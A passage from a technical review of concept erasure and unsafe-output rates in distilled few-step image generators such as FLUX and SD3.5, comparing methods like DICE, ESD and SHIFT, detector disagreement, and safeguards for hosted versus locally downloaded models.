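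The straight path mainly protects image quality. Without it, two of the three models score as safer on both detectors, but their images visibly degrade. Matching the frozen student matters more for erasure, at least on Turbo and schnell, which is surprising because that term is meant to preserve the model. This may be because the flow-matching loss, computed on these latents, trains the student to rebuild the nude image that DICE started from. The ablation doesn't cover the attention term, so its contribution is unknown.

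### The two detectors disagree

After DICE, SD-Checker still flags 43% of Turbo's images, while NudeNet flags 3%. SD-Checker flagged about twice as many images as NudeNet before erasure and about thirteen times as many afterwards. With five images per prompt, SD-Checker flags at least one for 75% of prompts, down from 87%.

The detectors measure different things. Ziv and Sharif count a NudeNet detection only if it belongs to one of five classes of exposed body parts. SD-Checker compares the whole image with a list of unsafe concepts, so a clothed figure in a sexual pose could trigger it. DICE may therefore be removing exposed bodies but leaving sexual images, it may be producing nudity that NudeNet misses, or SD-Checker may be responding to harmless features. An operator who forbids only nudity could accept the first outcome, but one who forbids sexual content in general could not.

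Human evaluation could settle this, but Ziv and Sharif used only automated detectors because they didn't want to show explicit images to annotators. Until someone has people check the images, the 3% figure is better evidence about visible body parts than about sexual content as a whole.

### Other methods tested on few-step models

Ziv and Sharif say that DICE is, to their knowledge, the first erasure method tailored to few-step models. A year earlier, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, had already erased concepts from FLUX.1 [schnell] with a quite different method, which compares only finished images. Training pushes the image for an unwanted prompt towards what the original model draws from the same noise with an empty prompt, and keeps the images for neutral prompts as they were. The gradient passes back through every sampling step,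 as in ReNO, so training takes much less compute when there are few steps.

The method switches off selected neurons instead of adjusting weights. With 20 training prompts, it cut the share of images with nudity from 64% to 4% on prompts containing words such as "topless", compared with 22% for ESD. On I2P's nudity prompts, the share fell from 30% to 9%. Small objects were harder to remove, and a vision-language model still detected guns, knives or drugs in 43% of the images that should have lacked them.

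Patel and colleagues train on pairs of images. The student draws an unsafe picture, and an editing step turns it into a safe one with the same layout. Their method, CePU, uses the self-consistency that few-step students learn. Write f(x, t) for the student's estimate of the finished image when x is at noise level t, and s for a slightly lower noise level. Then

Δ(x) = ‖f(x, t) − f(x, s)‖² − (the same quantity for the frozen student)

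loss = −log σ(−β · [Δ(safe image) − Δ(unsafe image)])

where σ is the sigmoid function and β controls how closely the model stays to its frozen copy. Under the unsafe prompt, training makes the student's estimates more consistent for the safe image and less consistent for the unsafe one. A further term protects the safe prompts.

On four-step SD-Turbo, CePU reduced NudeNet's detections on I2P from 308 to 3. Three versions of ESD, which train different layers, left 235, 85 and 15 detections. The version that left 15 also badly degraded the images, reducing the CLIP score from 0.313 to 0.259. This agrees with Ziv and Sharif's finding that ESD works poorly on adversarially distilled students.

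Patel and colleagues also argue that ordinary preference training fails on few-step models, but in their own tests the standard method, direct preference optimisation, cut nudity detections by 93%, to 21. CePU's clearer advantage is that it changed harmless images about half as much. CePU takes about 15 minutes on one A5000, and Patel and colleagues report that it performs about as well as erasing the concept from the base model and then distilling that model. This weakens the case for erasing before distillation, although their student models were distilled from older and smaller models than FLUX.

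### Several concepts at once

Each DICE run erases one concept, and Ziv and Sharif trained separate models for nudity and violence. An operator who needs to block a dozen concepts can't simply repeat the process, since each new LoRA may disturb the earlier ones.

*FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a way round this on FLUX.1 [schnell]. The researchers train twelve single-concept erasers, covering nudity, artists' styles and objects, then distil them into one LoRA. This student LoRA follows its own sampling path and learns at each step to match whichever eraser fits the prompt. On ordinary captions, it learns to match the original model. More of the training goes to the concepts that are hardest to remove.

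On I2P, erasing all twelve concepts with the combined LoRA reduced NudeNet's detections from 602 to 66, compared with 53 for the eraser trained on nudity alone. FID hardly changed. ESD left 482 detections when it was used to erase all twelve concepts together. One LoRA can therefore hold many erasures with little loss of effectiveness or image quality. However, Sun and colleagues sampled schnell with 12 steps, three times its usual maximum, and don't report how the combined LoRA performs at four.

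### Forgetting during distillation

A developer who is about to distil a model could also make forgetting part of the distillation. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Score Forgetting Distillation*, do this with a setup much like DMD's, with a frozen teacher T and a second network F that tracks the student. For a concept that the student should keep, training closes the gap between their predictions on that concept:

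‖T(keep) − F(keep)‖²

For a concept that it should forget, the teacher receives a safe substitute while F receives the original prompt:

‖T(substitute) − F(forget)‖²

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two terms. Given the prompt "Brad Pitt", the student thus learns to generate what the teacher generates for "a middle aged man". The method needs no real images, because the student generates its own training data in one step.

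The main tests used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two sets of small images with ten object classes each. On CIFAR-10, a classifier no longer recognised the forgotten class in 99.6% of the student's images. The student's FID on the other nine classes was 5.35 with one step, better than the 7.94 of a model retrained without that class and sampled for 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues also tried distilling first and forgetting afterwards. This was faster at forgetting, reaching 99.5% and an FID of 5.73 within about 1,500 forgetting steps, but longer training made the images worse, and distilling and forgetting together gave the better final model.

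They used the two-stage version for the celebrity and nudity results on Stable Diffusion:

| Model | Steps | Inappropriate images on I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 50 | 28.5% | 31.9 |
| One-step student, no forgetting | 1 | 26.9% | 31.2 |
| One-step student, negative prompt in training | 1 | 21.0% | 31.2 |
| One-step student, two-stage forgetting | 1 | 11.0% | 30.3 |
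| ESD | 50 | 16.9% | 30.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 50 | 14.1% | 30.8 |

The third row is a direct test of building a negative prompt into a student. Chen and colleagues replaced the empty prompt in the teacher's guidance with a list of unsafe words and otherwise distilled as usual. This removed about a fifth of the inappropriate images without lowering the CLIP score, while the explicit forgetting loss removed well over half.

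The two-stage version amounts to erasing concepts from a finished student model, so these results don't show that forgetting during distillation is better for text-to-image models. The evidence that it is better comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images. The tests did not include FLUX or SD3.5.

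## Do faster models produce more unsafe images?

If distillation only removes controls, restoring them is enough to make a fast model as safe as its teacher. If it also makes the model more likely to produce an unsafe image from the same prompt, the restored controls have more to correct, and developers have a stronger reason to change the training itself.

### Teachers and students on the same prompts

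Ziv and Sharif compared two students with their known teachers on the explicit NSFW-1k prompts, without safeguards. They ran each model at its default number of steps. The last column gives Q16's results on their violence prompts.

| Model | NudeNet | NudeNet, any of five | SD-Checker | SD-Checker, any of five | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% | 62.3% |
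| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% | 56.4% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (teacher) | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 90.2% | 59.7% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] (teacher undisclosed) | 23.5% | 51.9% | 56.2% | 80.2% | 59.7% |

Both students produced more nudity than their teachers on all four measures. The NudeNet gaps are 8.0 points for SD3.5 and 7.2 for FLUX, too large to be due to chance with 5,000 images per model. The difference also holds among the most explicit images. Ziv and Sharif ranked the SD3.5 images by their highest similarity to any of SD-Checker's unsafe concepts, and 77% of the images with a similarity above 0.25 came from Turbo.

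The gaps are proportionally smaller when measured by the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image out of five. Turbo's rate is a third higher than its teacher's per image but only 12% higher per prompt. Among prompts that produced any nudity, it appeared in an average of 2.3 of the five images from SD3.5 Large and 2.8 from Turbo. Many of the extra unsafe images therefore come from prompts that were already risky, which is expected because the student models' images vary less.

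FLUX SCFM produced more violent images than its teacher, but SD3.5 Turbo produced fewer. The finding that students are less safe in both families therefore holds for nudity but not for unsafe content in general.

Speed is also a minor part of the problem on these prompts. Replacing Turbo with SD3.5 Large would reduce the number of images that NudeNet flags by only about a quarter.

### Fewer steps from the same weights

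Running the same model at two step counts prevents differences in training from affecting the comparison. Ziv and Sharif did this with both teacher models, going down to 16 steps, where the images are still coherent.

| Model | Steps | NudeNet | NudeNet, any of five | SD-Checker | SD-Checker, any of five | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% | 62.3% |
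| SD3.5 Large | 16 | 24.9% | 53.9% | 55.7% | 83.7% | 64.2% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 50 | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 16 | 28.1% | 58.9% | 61.2% | 84.2% | 55.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rise, but most of the changes are small. If the 5,000 images were independent, chance could produce a difference of up to about 1.7 points in the NudeNet rate. So the 2.5-point rise for FLUX.1 [dev] is probably real, while the 0.6-point rise for SD3.5 Large could easily be noise. The SD-Checker rate for [dev] hardly changes. Nudity-erased versions of both models also became slightly less safe at 16 steps.

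Ziv and Sharif also tested the low step counts that fast models use. They generated 200 images per setting for the prompt "A photo of a gorgeous woman, erotic", using the same seeds throughout, and measured the images' CLIP similarity to the word "nudity". The average rose from 0.239 to 0.261 as [dev]'s steps fell from 50 to eight, and from 0.231 to 0.248 as Turbo's fell from eight to one. The trend is consistent, but it comes from a single prompt, and CLIP similarity doesn't measure the share of images that are unsafe.

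Over the measured range, step count explains 2.5 points of the 7.2-point gap between teacher and student for FLUX, and at most 0.6 points of the 8.0-point gap for SD3.5. Either the effect of step count grows sharply below 16 steps, or something else about the students matters more.

### Results that point the other way

FLUX.1 [schnell] produced slightly less nudity than FLUX.1 [dev] on all four measures, but more violence. Ziv and Sharif reasonably leave [schnell] out of their teacher–student comparison because [dev] may not be its teacher. Still, its results show that a four-step model doesn't necessarily produce more nudity than a 50-step model from the same family.

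The two models also give nearly equal results on the milder I2P prompts. In their tests of SHIFT, the hidden-state steering method, Konovalova and colleagues list 612 NudeNet detections for unprotected schnell at four steps and 605 for [dev] at 28. For breasts and genitals alone, the totals are 200 and 199. These figures count body parts, not images, and the [dev] baselines come from the EraseAnything paper, so the settings may not match exactly. Sun and colleagues counted 602 on schnell at 12 steps, which also gives no sign that the number of steps has a large effect on I2P results.

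*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) directly challenges this. It tested the same SD3.5 pair on 1,184 unsafe prompts, with ten images each, and scored the images with OpenAI's Moderation API, which agreed with human labels on 89% of a 400-image sample. On TemplateLong, a set of 30 detailed prompts, the API flagged 28% of SD3.5 Large's images and 20% of Turbo's. When the team added an output filter, fewer unsafe images from Turbo got past it on all five prompt sets, for example 3.4% against 7.3% on prompts from the image-search site Lexica.

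The study's second classifier gave a mixed result, with Turbo higher on three sets and lower on two. This classifier agreed with people less often than the first, 74% of the time. TemplateLong is so small that a few prompts could account for the difference. The study therefore doesn't establish that Turbo is safer, but it casts doubt on a general rule that the student is less safe.

Damaged images further complicate the comparison. For 50 prompts from the message board 4chan, Leng and colleagues found that 80% of SD3.5 Large's images and 66% of Turbo's were garbled or showed only text. The API counted nearly all of these images as safe. Because SD3.5 Large produced more of them, it should have looked safer than Turbo, so the damaged images can't explain Turbo's lower scores.

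### Other teacher–student pairs

*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gap, between SDXL and two of its students. The study used 1,787 prompts covering sexual content, hate, violence and other harms, and scored the images with a classifier trained on human labels. The table also includes two teacher-student pairs from studies of safeguards. One includes the one-step student that Chen and colleagues trained for *Score Forgetting Distillation*, and the other includes the four-step student used to test VESFlow.

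| Teacher | Student | Prompts | Teacher's unsafe rate | Student's unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | SDXL Turbo | T2ISafety | 17% | 49% |
| SDXL | SDXL Lightning | T2ISafety | 17% | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | One-step student | I2P | 28.5% | 26.9% |
| FLUX.1-lite-8B | Four-step student | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | 65% | 71% |
| FLUX.1-lite-8B | Four-step student | MMA-Diffusion, nudity | 67% | 42% |
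| FLUX.1-lite-8B | Four-step student | Ring-A-Bell, violence | 82% | 81% |

The 32-point gap is weak evidence about distillation until someone repeats the SDXL measurement, because SDXL's score is unusually low. None of the other 14 models that Li and colleagues tested had an unsafe rate below 35%, and the scores of SDXL Turbo and SDXL Lightning are ordinary by comparison. SDXL may really be much safer, in which case distillation removed most of that advantage. But *ART* (2024), which tests models with harmless-looking prompts, found that SDXL produced harmful images more often than other versions of Stable Diffusion.

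The other two pairs show no general rise in unsafe images. The student of Stable Diffusion 1.4 was slightly safer than its teacher. The FLUX.1-lite-8B student was much safer on the MMA-Diffusion prompts. Its nudity rate was higher on Ring-A-Bell, but that result comes from only 79 prompts and could be due to chance.

Latent consistency models and the fast models of 2026, such as FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image-Flash, appear to have no published comparison of this kind.

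### What differs besides speed

Guidance strength is the most obvious confound in the FLUX pair. Ziv and Sharif ran the SCFM student at a scale of 5 and [dev] at 3.5. Guidance amplifies what the prompt describes, and NSFW-1k prompts describe nudity. They also compared each model's velocity for "nudity" with its velocity for an empty prompt. The average size of the difference was 64 for [dev] at 3.5 and 90 for the student at 5, a ratio of 1.4, which is also the ratio of the two scales. At matched scales, the two models were nearly identical on this measure. Higher guidance could therefore account for much of the student's higher unsafe rate, although no one has checked this on finished images.

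The SD3.5 pair has the same problem, and it is harder to fix because the guidance strength built into Turbo is undisclosed. SD3.5 Large ran at a guidance scale of 3.5. *ART* found that changing the guidance scale affected the rate of unsafe images differently across categories of harm, which might help explain why Turbo produced more nudity but less violence.

A student may also score worse because it follows prompts more closely. On NSFW-1k, a model that fails to follow the prompt or produces a garbled image scores as safer than one that draws what the prompt describes. Turbo's lower share of damaged images in Leng and colleagues' test fits this explanation. Its slightly lower HPSv2 score doesn't rule it out, because that score also depends on how attractive the image is.

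The detectors are another source of uncertainty. Ziv and Sharif kept NudeNet's default threshold of 0.2, while Konovalova and colleagues used 0.6. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.8 because lower ones give many false alarms. If students' images trigger more false alarms, some of the NudeNet gap does not come from nudity. Rescoring the existing images at a higher threshold would test this. SD-Checker also shows the gap, but its labels matched people's on only 59% of the images in Leng and colleagues' sample. Part of that disagreement may come from the violent, hateful and political images in the sample.

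Training a model on new images could raise its unsafe rate even if all of those images were harmless. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained a flow-matching model from scratch on about 8 million images, after removing every image that a safety classifier flagged. On a mostly adversarial set of 10,000 prompts, 16.6% of its outputs were still unsafe. They then fine-tuned it on about 3,000 attractive images that four classifiers all rated safe, and the unsafe rate rose to 25.3%. Six other versions of the model, trained on different mixtures of data, also became less safe after the same fine-tuning. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning raised the unsafe rate by making the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, regardless of what the new images showed.

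Distillation is also further training, so filtering the SCFM student's training images doesn't rule out a similar effect. But the comparison is loose, because SCFM takes its targets from the teacher's velocities, while ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the images.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

FLUX.1 [dev] and its SCFM student are the best pair for a controlled test because the teacher is known, both models accept a guidance scale, and training another student takes little compute. Each comparison below would vary only one thing.

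| Comparison | Held constant | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each model at several step counts | Weights and guidance scale | Step count |
| Each model at scales of 1, 2, 3.5 and 5 | Weights and step count | Guidance strength |
| Teacher and student at the same scale and step count | Guidance and step count | What few-step training changed |
| Students trained on filtered, unfiltered and teacher-made images | Distillation method and sampling settings | Training data |
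| Teacher fine-tuned on the student's images without shortening its steps | Images and number of updates | Further training in itself |

The guidance test should come first because it needs no training. If lowering the student's guidance scale to 3.5 cuts its NudeNet rate from 32.8% to about 25.6%, the higher scale explains the FLUX gap, and an operator can close the gap by lowering the scale. If the rate stays near 32.8%, the cause is few-step sampling or the training behind it. The teacher and student can both run at eight steps, but that is low for [dev] and high for the student, so the experimenters would have to report damaged images separately.

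The training comparisons need several students per condition. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on the same filtered data with different random seeds, and their average unsafe rates ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. Students that start from the same teacher should vary less, but a difference of two or three points between single students would still be weak evidence that the conditions differ.

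Tests should also include suggestive and harmless prompts. In Friedrich and colleagues' study, the share of unsafe training images clearly affected the results for adversarial prompts but not for harmless ones, where every model's unsafe rate was about 1%. Distillation may likewise make a model riskier for people who seek out unsafe images while changing little for everyone else. Ziv and Sharif's study can't show whether it does, because its prompts were explicit.

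SD3.5 needs a different test because Turbo's guidance can't be adjusted. Experimenters could run SD3.5 Large at a range of guidance scales and check whether any one reproduces both Turbo's higher nudity rate and its lower violence rate. If none does, guidance strength alone can't explain how Turbo differs from its teacher.

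## Do unsafe-concept directions survive distillation?

Steering and erasure both need a representation of the unsafe concept inside the model, usually a direction to push away from. SHIFT takes this direction from hidden states, and ESD takes it from the difference between two predictions. If distillation distorts the direction, both safeguards should work less well on fast models, and developers couldn't reuse a teacher's safeguards on its student. The evidence seems to conflict, because the direction looks largely lost in the fast models' predictions but largely intact in their hidden states.

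### The direction in the predictions

Ziv and Sharif measured how much the word "nudity" changes the velocity:

δ = v(z, "nudity", t) − v(z, ∅, t)

They made 1,000 noisy latents by mixing real photographs with noise at random levels, and gave the same latents to every model. They then used cosine similarity to compare each student's δ with that of a full-step model from the same family. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

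| Student | Compared with | Cosine | Length of the student's δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | SD3.5 Large | 0.30 | 1.2 to 3.9 times as long |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.07 | 2 to 5 times as long |
| FLUX SCFM | FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.64 | 1.4 times as long |

Multiplying the cosine by the length roughly estimates how far "nudity" still moves each student along the full-step model's direction. It moves the SCFM student about 0.9 times as far as its teacher, so the student has kept nearly all of the original movement and added some movement in other directions. It moves [schnell] only 0.14 to 0.35 times as far as [dev].

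The velocities have lengths between about 650 and 800 in all five models. On [dev], δ has a length of 64, so "nudity" changes the prediction by less than a tenth of its length. Because δ is a small difference between two long vectors, a modest error in either prediction can obscure it.

Turbo's cosine of 0.30 is better evidence about distillation than [schnell]'s 0.07, because [dev] may not be [schnell]'s teacher. Neither figure has a control, such as the cosine for an unrelated word, so it is hard to say how much of the concept 0.30 represents.

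### Guidance explains the length but not the rotation

Ziv and Sharif name baked-in guidance as a main cause of the distortion. Suppose a student matched its teacher's guided prediction exactly at scale ω and left the prediction for the empty prompt alone. Its direction would then be

δ = ω · δ*

where δ* is the teacher's direction. The student's δ would be ω times as long, but the cosine would be exactly 1. To rotate the direction, the student has to make errors:

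δ = ω · δ* + e_c − e_∅

Here e_c and e_∅ are its errors on the concept prompt and the empty prompt. The error e_∅ could be large because LADD and SCFM never train the empty-prompt prediction directly, although training changes the weights that produce it.

FLUX.1 [dev] takes the guidance scale as an input, so the effect of guidance on δ could be tested directly. Raising the scale from 1 to 3.5 lengthened δ from 17.8 to 64.1, a factor of 3.6, almost exactly as the formula predicts. Its cosine with [schnell]'s direction barely changed, from 0.055 to 0.068. Guidance therefore explains the extra length on this model but almost none of the rotation.

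The extra length may not do any harm either. If it did, training the erasure at a scale of 1 should help. Ziv and Sharif tried this with EraseAnything and then generated images at each model's usual scale.

| Model | Before erasure | Erased at the usual scale | Erased at scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 25.6% | 8.2% | 13.8% |
| FLUX SCFM | 32.8% | 16.3% | 26.3% |

These are NudeNet rates on NSFW-1k. Erasing at scale 1 left more nudity on both models and didn't improve image quality. One likely reason is that ESD-style training moves the prediction by (1 + η) · δ, so a shorter δ means a smaller change. At scale 1, [dev] would need an η of about 6 to match the change that η = 1 gives at the usual scale. The edit also had to transfer from the guidance scale used in training to the one used in sampling. The test therefore doesn't rule out some harm from guidance, but it doesn't support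 the theory.

FLUX.1 [dev] is a counterexample. Guidance is distilled into its weights, and its δ is 3.6 times as long as at scale 1. Yet ESD removed 78% of its unsafe images, compared with 66% for SD3.5 Large, which applies guidance externally.

### Hidden states keep the concept

Konovalova and colleagues computed SHIFT's steering vectors on four-step [schnell] and used them on 28-step [dev]. These vectors worked almost as well as vectors computed on [dev] itself.

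| Test on FLUX.1 [dev] | No steering | [dev]'s own vectors | [schnell]'s vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detections on I2P | 605 | 152 | 156 |
| The same, without the relevance gate | 605 | 79 | 83 |
| CLIP match to "Snoopy", without the gate | 27.4 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| Van Gogh prompts still giving his style | 68% | 10% | 20% |

Konovalova and colleagues also compared the nudity vectors directly. Across the 19 blocks that SHIFT steers, the average cosine between the two models' vectors was 0.71, and the lowest was 0.54. For a different concept it was 0.25, and for random directions zero. Some of this agreement may be unrelated to distillation, because both models use the same text encoders. But [schnell] still represents the concept. At the first step, simple linear classifiers could distinguish hidden states with a concept from those without it, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.95 (0.5 is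 chance and 1 is perfect) over seven unsafe categories and Snoopy.

SDXL Turbo is known to be distilled from SDXL, so results on this pair avoid the doubt about the teacher. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) steers the outputs of the cross-attention layers. It computes a vector from a single step of SDXL Turbo and applies it at every step of SDXL. It does the same with Sana-Sprint and its teacher Sana, and shows the vectors removing Snoopy and Van Gogh's style. Its main safety figures don't measure transfer, because they are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has no Turbo version.

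Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, using one-step runs on 1.5 million prompts. Without further training, the autoencoders reconstructed most of the variation in the same blocks of SDXL throughout a 20-step run. Switching individual features on or off also changed SDXL's images in recognisable ways. With CFG on, Surkov and colleagues had to add a feature in the prompted pass and subtract it in the empty-prompt pass, because adding it in both cancelled its effects. An operator who moves a steering vector from a student to a teacher that runs CFG may face the same problem.

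### Adapters usually carry over, but not always

Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, tested whether changes to the weights survive distillation by training small adapters on SDXL and loading them, without retraining, onto four distilled versions (DMD2, LCM, Turbo and Lightning). Some adapters were Concept Sliders, LoRAs that turn one attribute, such as age, up or down. Others came from DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, which teach a model a new subject or style from example pictures. The table gives the percentage change in CLIP score between the original image and the edited one. A higher figure means a stronger edit.

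| Model | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour style | Crayon style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 | 26.8 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 29.8 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 | 28.9 |

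On average, the adapters kept between 87% and 103% of their effect. Individual results varied more. For example, the smile slider was more than twice as strong on Turbo as on Lightning. Gandikota and Bau also moved adapters from students to SDXL, but they show the results only in pictures and left out LCM, on which they had trouble training adapters. None of the adapters concerned an unsafe concept. The closest safety evidence is Ziv and Sharif's transfer test, in which an erasure LoRA trained on the teacher worked better on the student than one trained on the student itself.

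*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports consistent scores for an origami-style LoRA after converting it from SDXL to SDXL's four-step LCM version.

Video models provide a counterexample. In *DART*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) loaded six LoRAs made for the 40-step video model Wan2.2 onto its four-step student. They scored each LoRA's effect on the student as a fraction of its effect on the teacher, so 1 means full retention and 0 means none. Scores ranged from −1.27 to 0.34 and averaged −0.46, which means the LoRAs tended to push the videos the wrong way. Reducing the LoRAs' strength to 75% raised the average to 0.12, and the team's own conversion method reached only 0.13.

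The geometry of the weights did not predict this. Li and colleagues found that all six LoRAs fitted the student almost equally well, with misalignments of about 0.27%. An erasure LoRA could therefore look compatible with a student and still fail, so a developer has to check the generated images.

### Predictions can differ while hidden states agree

The 0.07 and the 0.71 come from the same two models, so [schnell]'s undisclosed teacher can't explain the gap between them. The figures measure different things. SHIFT's vectors belong to the text tokens, which have no position in the picture. The velocity covers the whole image grid, so the velocity cosine is high only if "nudity" changes the same parts of the picture in the same way.

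A few-step student and a full-step model would fail that test at high noise levels even if they represented nudity in the same way. The student's first predictions are already close to finished pictures, so the difference between two of them includes pose, layout and background as well as nudity, as it does with CFG on one-step models.

Gandikota and Bau estimated the final image from each intermediate step and confirmed that the distilled models had set the composition by the end of the first step, whereas SDXL needed about 30% of its run. When they used SDXL for the first of a DMD2 student's four steps, the average difference between images for the same prompt rose from 0.264 to 0.350, above SDXL's own 0.337. Distillation seems to have changed how the first step turns noise into a composition much more than it changed the model's representation of concepts.

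If this explanation is right, the cosine between the two models' predictions should rise as the noise level falls, because a nearly clean latent already determines most of the composition. Ziv and Sharif report only the average cosine over all noise levels, but they could compute it for each level from the same measurements. It would also help to compare "a nude woman" with "a clothed woman" instead of the empty prompt in both models, because distillation never trained the empty-prompt prediction.

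Another reason not to read too much into the 0.07 is that ESD never uses the teacher's direction when it runs on a student. It needs the student's direction to lead away from nudity in the student's own images, which it can do without resembling the teacher's. On Turbo, where the cosine is 0.30, ESD still removed about half of the unsafe images.

### Other explanations for weak erasure

Ziv and Sharif tested whether distillation and erasure pull the weights in opposite directions, and found that the two objectives neither helped nor opposed each other during the first eighth of SCFM training on SD3.5 Large and FLUX.1 [dev]. At regular intervals they computed the SCFM weight update and the ESD update for "nudity", without applying the latter. The average cosine between the two lay between −0.016 and 0.011 at every range of noise levels. But SCFM is the lightest of the three distillation methods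 and distorts δ the least, and nobody has run the test on ADD or LADD, where erasure works less well.

The other cause Ziv and Sharif suspect is fragility. To measure it, they nudged the noisy latent slightly in several random directions and recorded the largest change in the velocity relative to the size of the nudge, then did the same with the weights. The table gives each student's median sensitivity relative to its full-step counterpart, next to results from their other tests.

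| Student | Cosine of δ | Sensitivity to the latent | Sensitivity to the weights | HPSv2 at one step | Unsafe images removed by ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 0.07 | 4.8 times | 4.4 times | 0.289 | 24% |
| SD3.5 Turbo | 0.30 | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 0.255 | 53% |
| FLUX SCFM | 0.64 | 1.0 times | 1.1 times | 0.220 | 74% |

The result for [schnell] held across the numbers and sizes of nudges tested. Its sensitivity to the latent stayed between 3.7 and 4.9 times that of [dev].

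ESD works worst on the student with the most distorted direction, which is also the most fragile student. The three students rank the same way on both measures, so the data can't show whether distortion or fragility explains the result. EraseAnything fits neither explanation, since it removed least on Turbo. Ziv and Sharif describe their measurements as a diagnosis, not a full causal account.

Some of this fragility may be a consequence of producing good images in one step. A flow-matching model's estimate of the finished image is x̄ = z − t · v, so v = (z − x̄) / t. Near pure noise, a full-step model's x̄ is a blurry average that hardly depends on the particular noise, and v changes about as much as z does. A model that draws a good picture in one step has to turn different noise into different pictures, so its x̄, and therefore v, must respond strongly to the noise. The table is consistent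 with this, because the students with better one-step images are also more sensitive. Methods that reduce the sensitivity might then also reduce one-step quality.

The same difficulty may protect student models from which developers have already erased a concept. ReFlux is an attack that trains a LoRA to bring an erased concept back, in effect running erasure in reverse. Ziv and Sharif report, without giving figures, that it did not meaningfully raise the rate of unsafe images on few-step models. They suggest that it fails for the same reasons as erasure.

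Patel and colleagues blame the training objective instead. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the predicted noise is proportional to the error in the implied image, so reducing one reduces the other. This doesn't hold for latent consistency models, because their output blends the implied image with the noisy latent in proportions that depend on the noise level. Preference training that scores the noise error therefore no longer scores the picture the model produces. This argument doesn't apply to the FLUX and SD3.5 students, where the error in the implied image x̄ is still t times the error in the velocity.

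Their second argument, which applies more widely, is that even a loss on the finished image does not preserve the agreement between neighbouring noise levels that lets a student skip steps. Their own method, CePU, trains on that agreement and never subtracts an empty-prompt prediction. It worked on SD-Turbo, an adversarially distilled student, so a developer can erase a concept from such a model without first recovering a clean direction for it.

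## Does safety have to move into training?

Whether safety has to move into training depends on who runs the sampler. A company that hosts a model can filter prompts, steer the network and check the results, whether the model takes one step or fifty. Someone who downloads the weights can skip all of these safeguards, so only the safeguards trained into the weights still apply. For this reason, Konovalova and colleagues limit their claims for SHIFT, which steers hidden states, to hosted inference and describe it as complementary to changing the weights.

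Fast models make local use more common. Black Forest Labs (2026) describes the FLUX.2 [klein] models as optimised for local deployment. According to its model card, even the undistilled 4B version fits in about 13 GB of graphics memory, so it runs on consumer graphics cards.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Downloaded weights | Effect of having only one to four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering prompts | Available | User can leave it out | None |
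| Steering hidden states | Available | User can leave it out | Small: SHIFT works at four steps |
| Checking partly formed images | Available | User can leave it out | Little time left to save |
| Checking finished images | Available | User can leave it out | None |
| Filtering training data | Applies | Applies unless the user fine-tunes the model | None |
| Erasure or safety training | Applies | Applies unless the user fine-tunes the model | Standard erasure methods remove less |

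### What the makers say they do

Model makers already do some safety work in training. Black Forest Labs says in its model card that it filtered FLUX.2's pre-training data for several categories of "not safe for work" content and for known child sexual abuse material. It also says it evaluated the models before release for the risk of producing such material or intimate images of people without their consent. The company may ban users and developers who break its policies, but it has no obvious way to detect someone running a model on their own computer.

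Black Forest Labs also hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack the models before each of its five open-weight FLUX.2 releases. These were the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [dev] and four [klein] models, so the tests covered distilled releases as well as the larger model. Distilled models need their own tests because a safety test on a teacher doesn't establish how its student behaves. But the statement shows only that the testing took place and doesn't include how often the models produced unsafe images.

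Stability AI adds safeguards to both the model weights and its hosted service. Its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* describes fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs" based on red teaming before release. On its own platform, the company also filters prompts and images and compares content with known abuse material. A safety LoRA makes the same kind of change as DICE, the erasure method for few-step students, so at least one maker already uses training to add safeguards.

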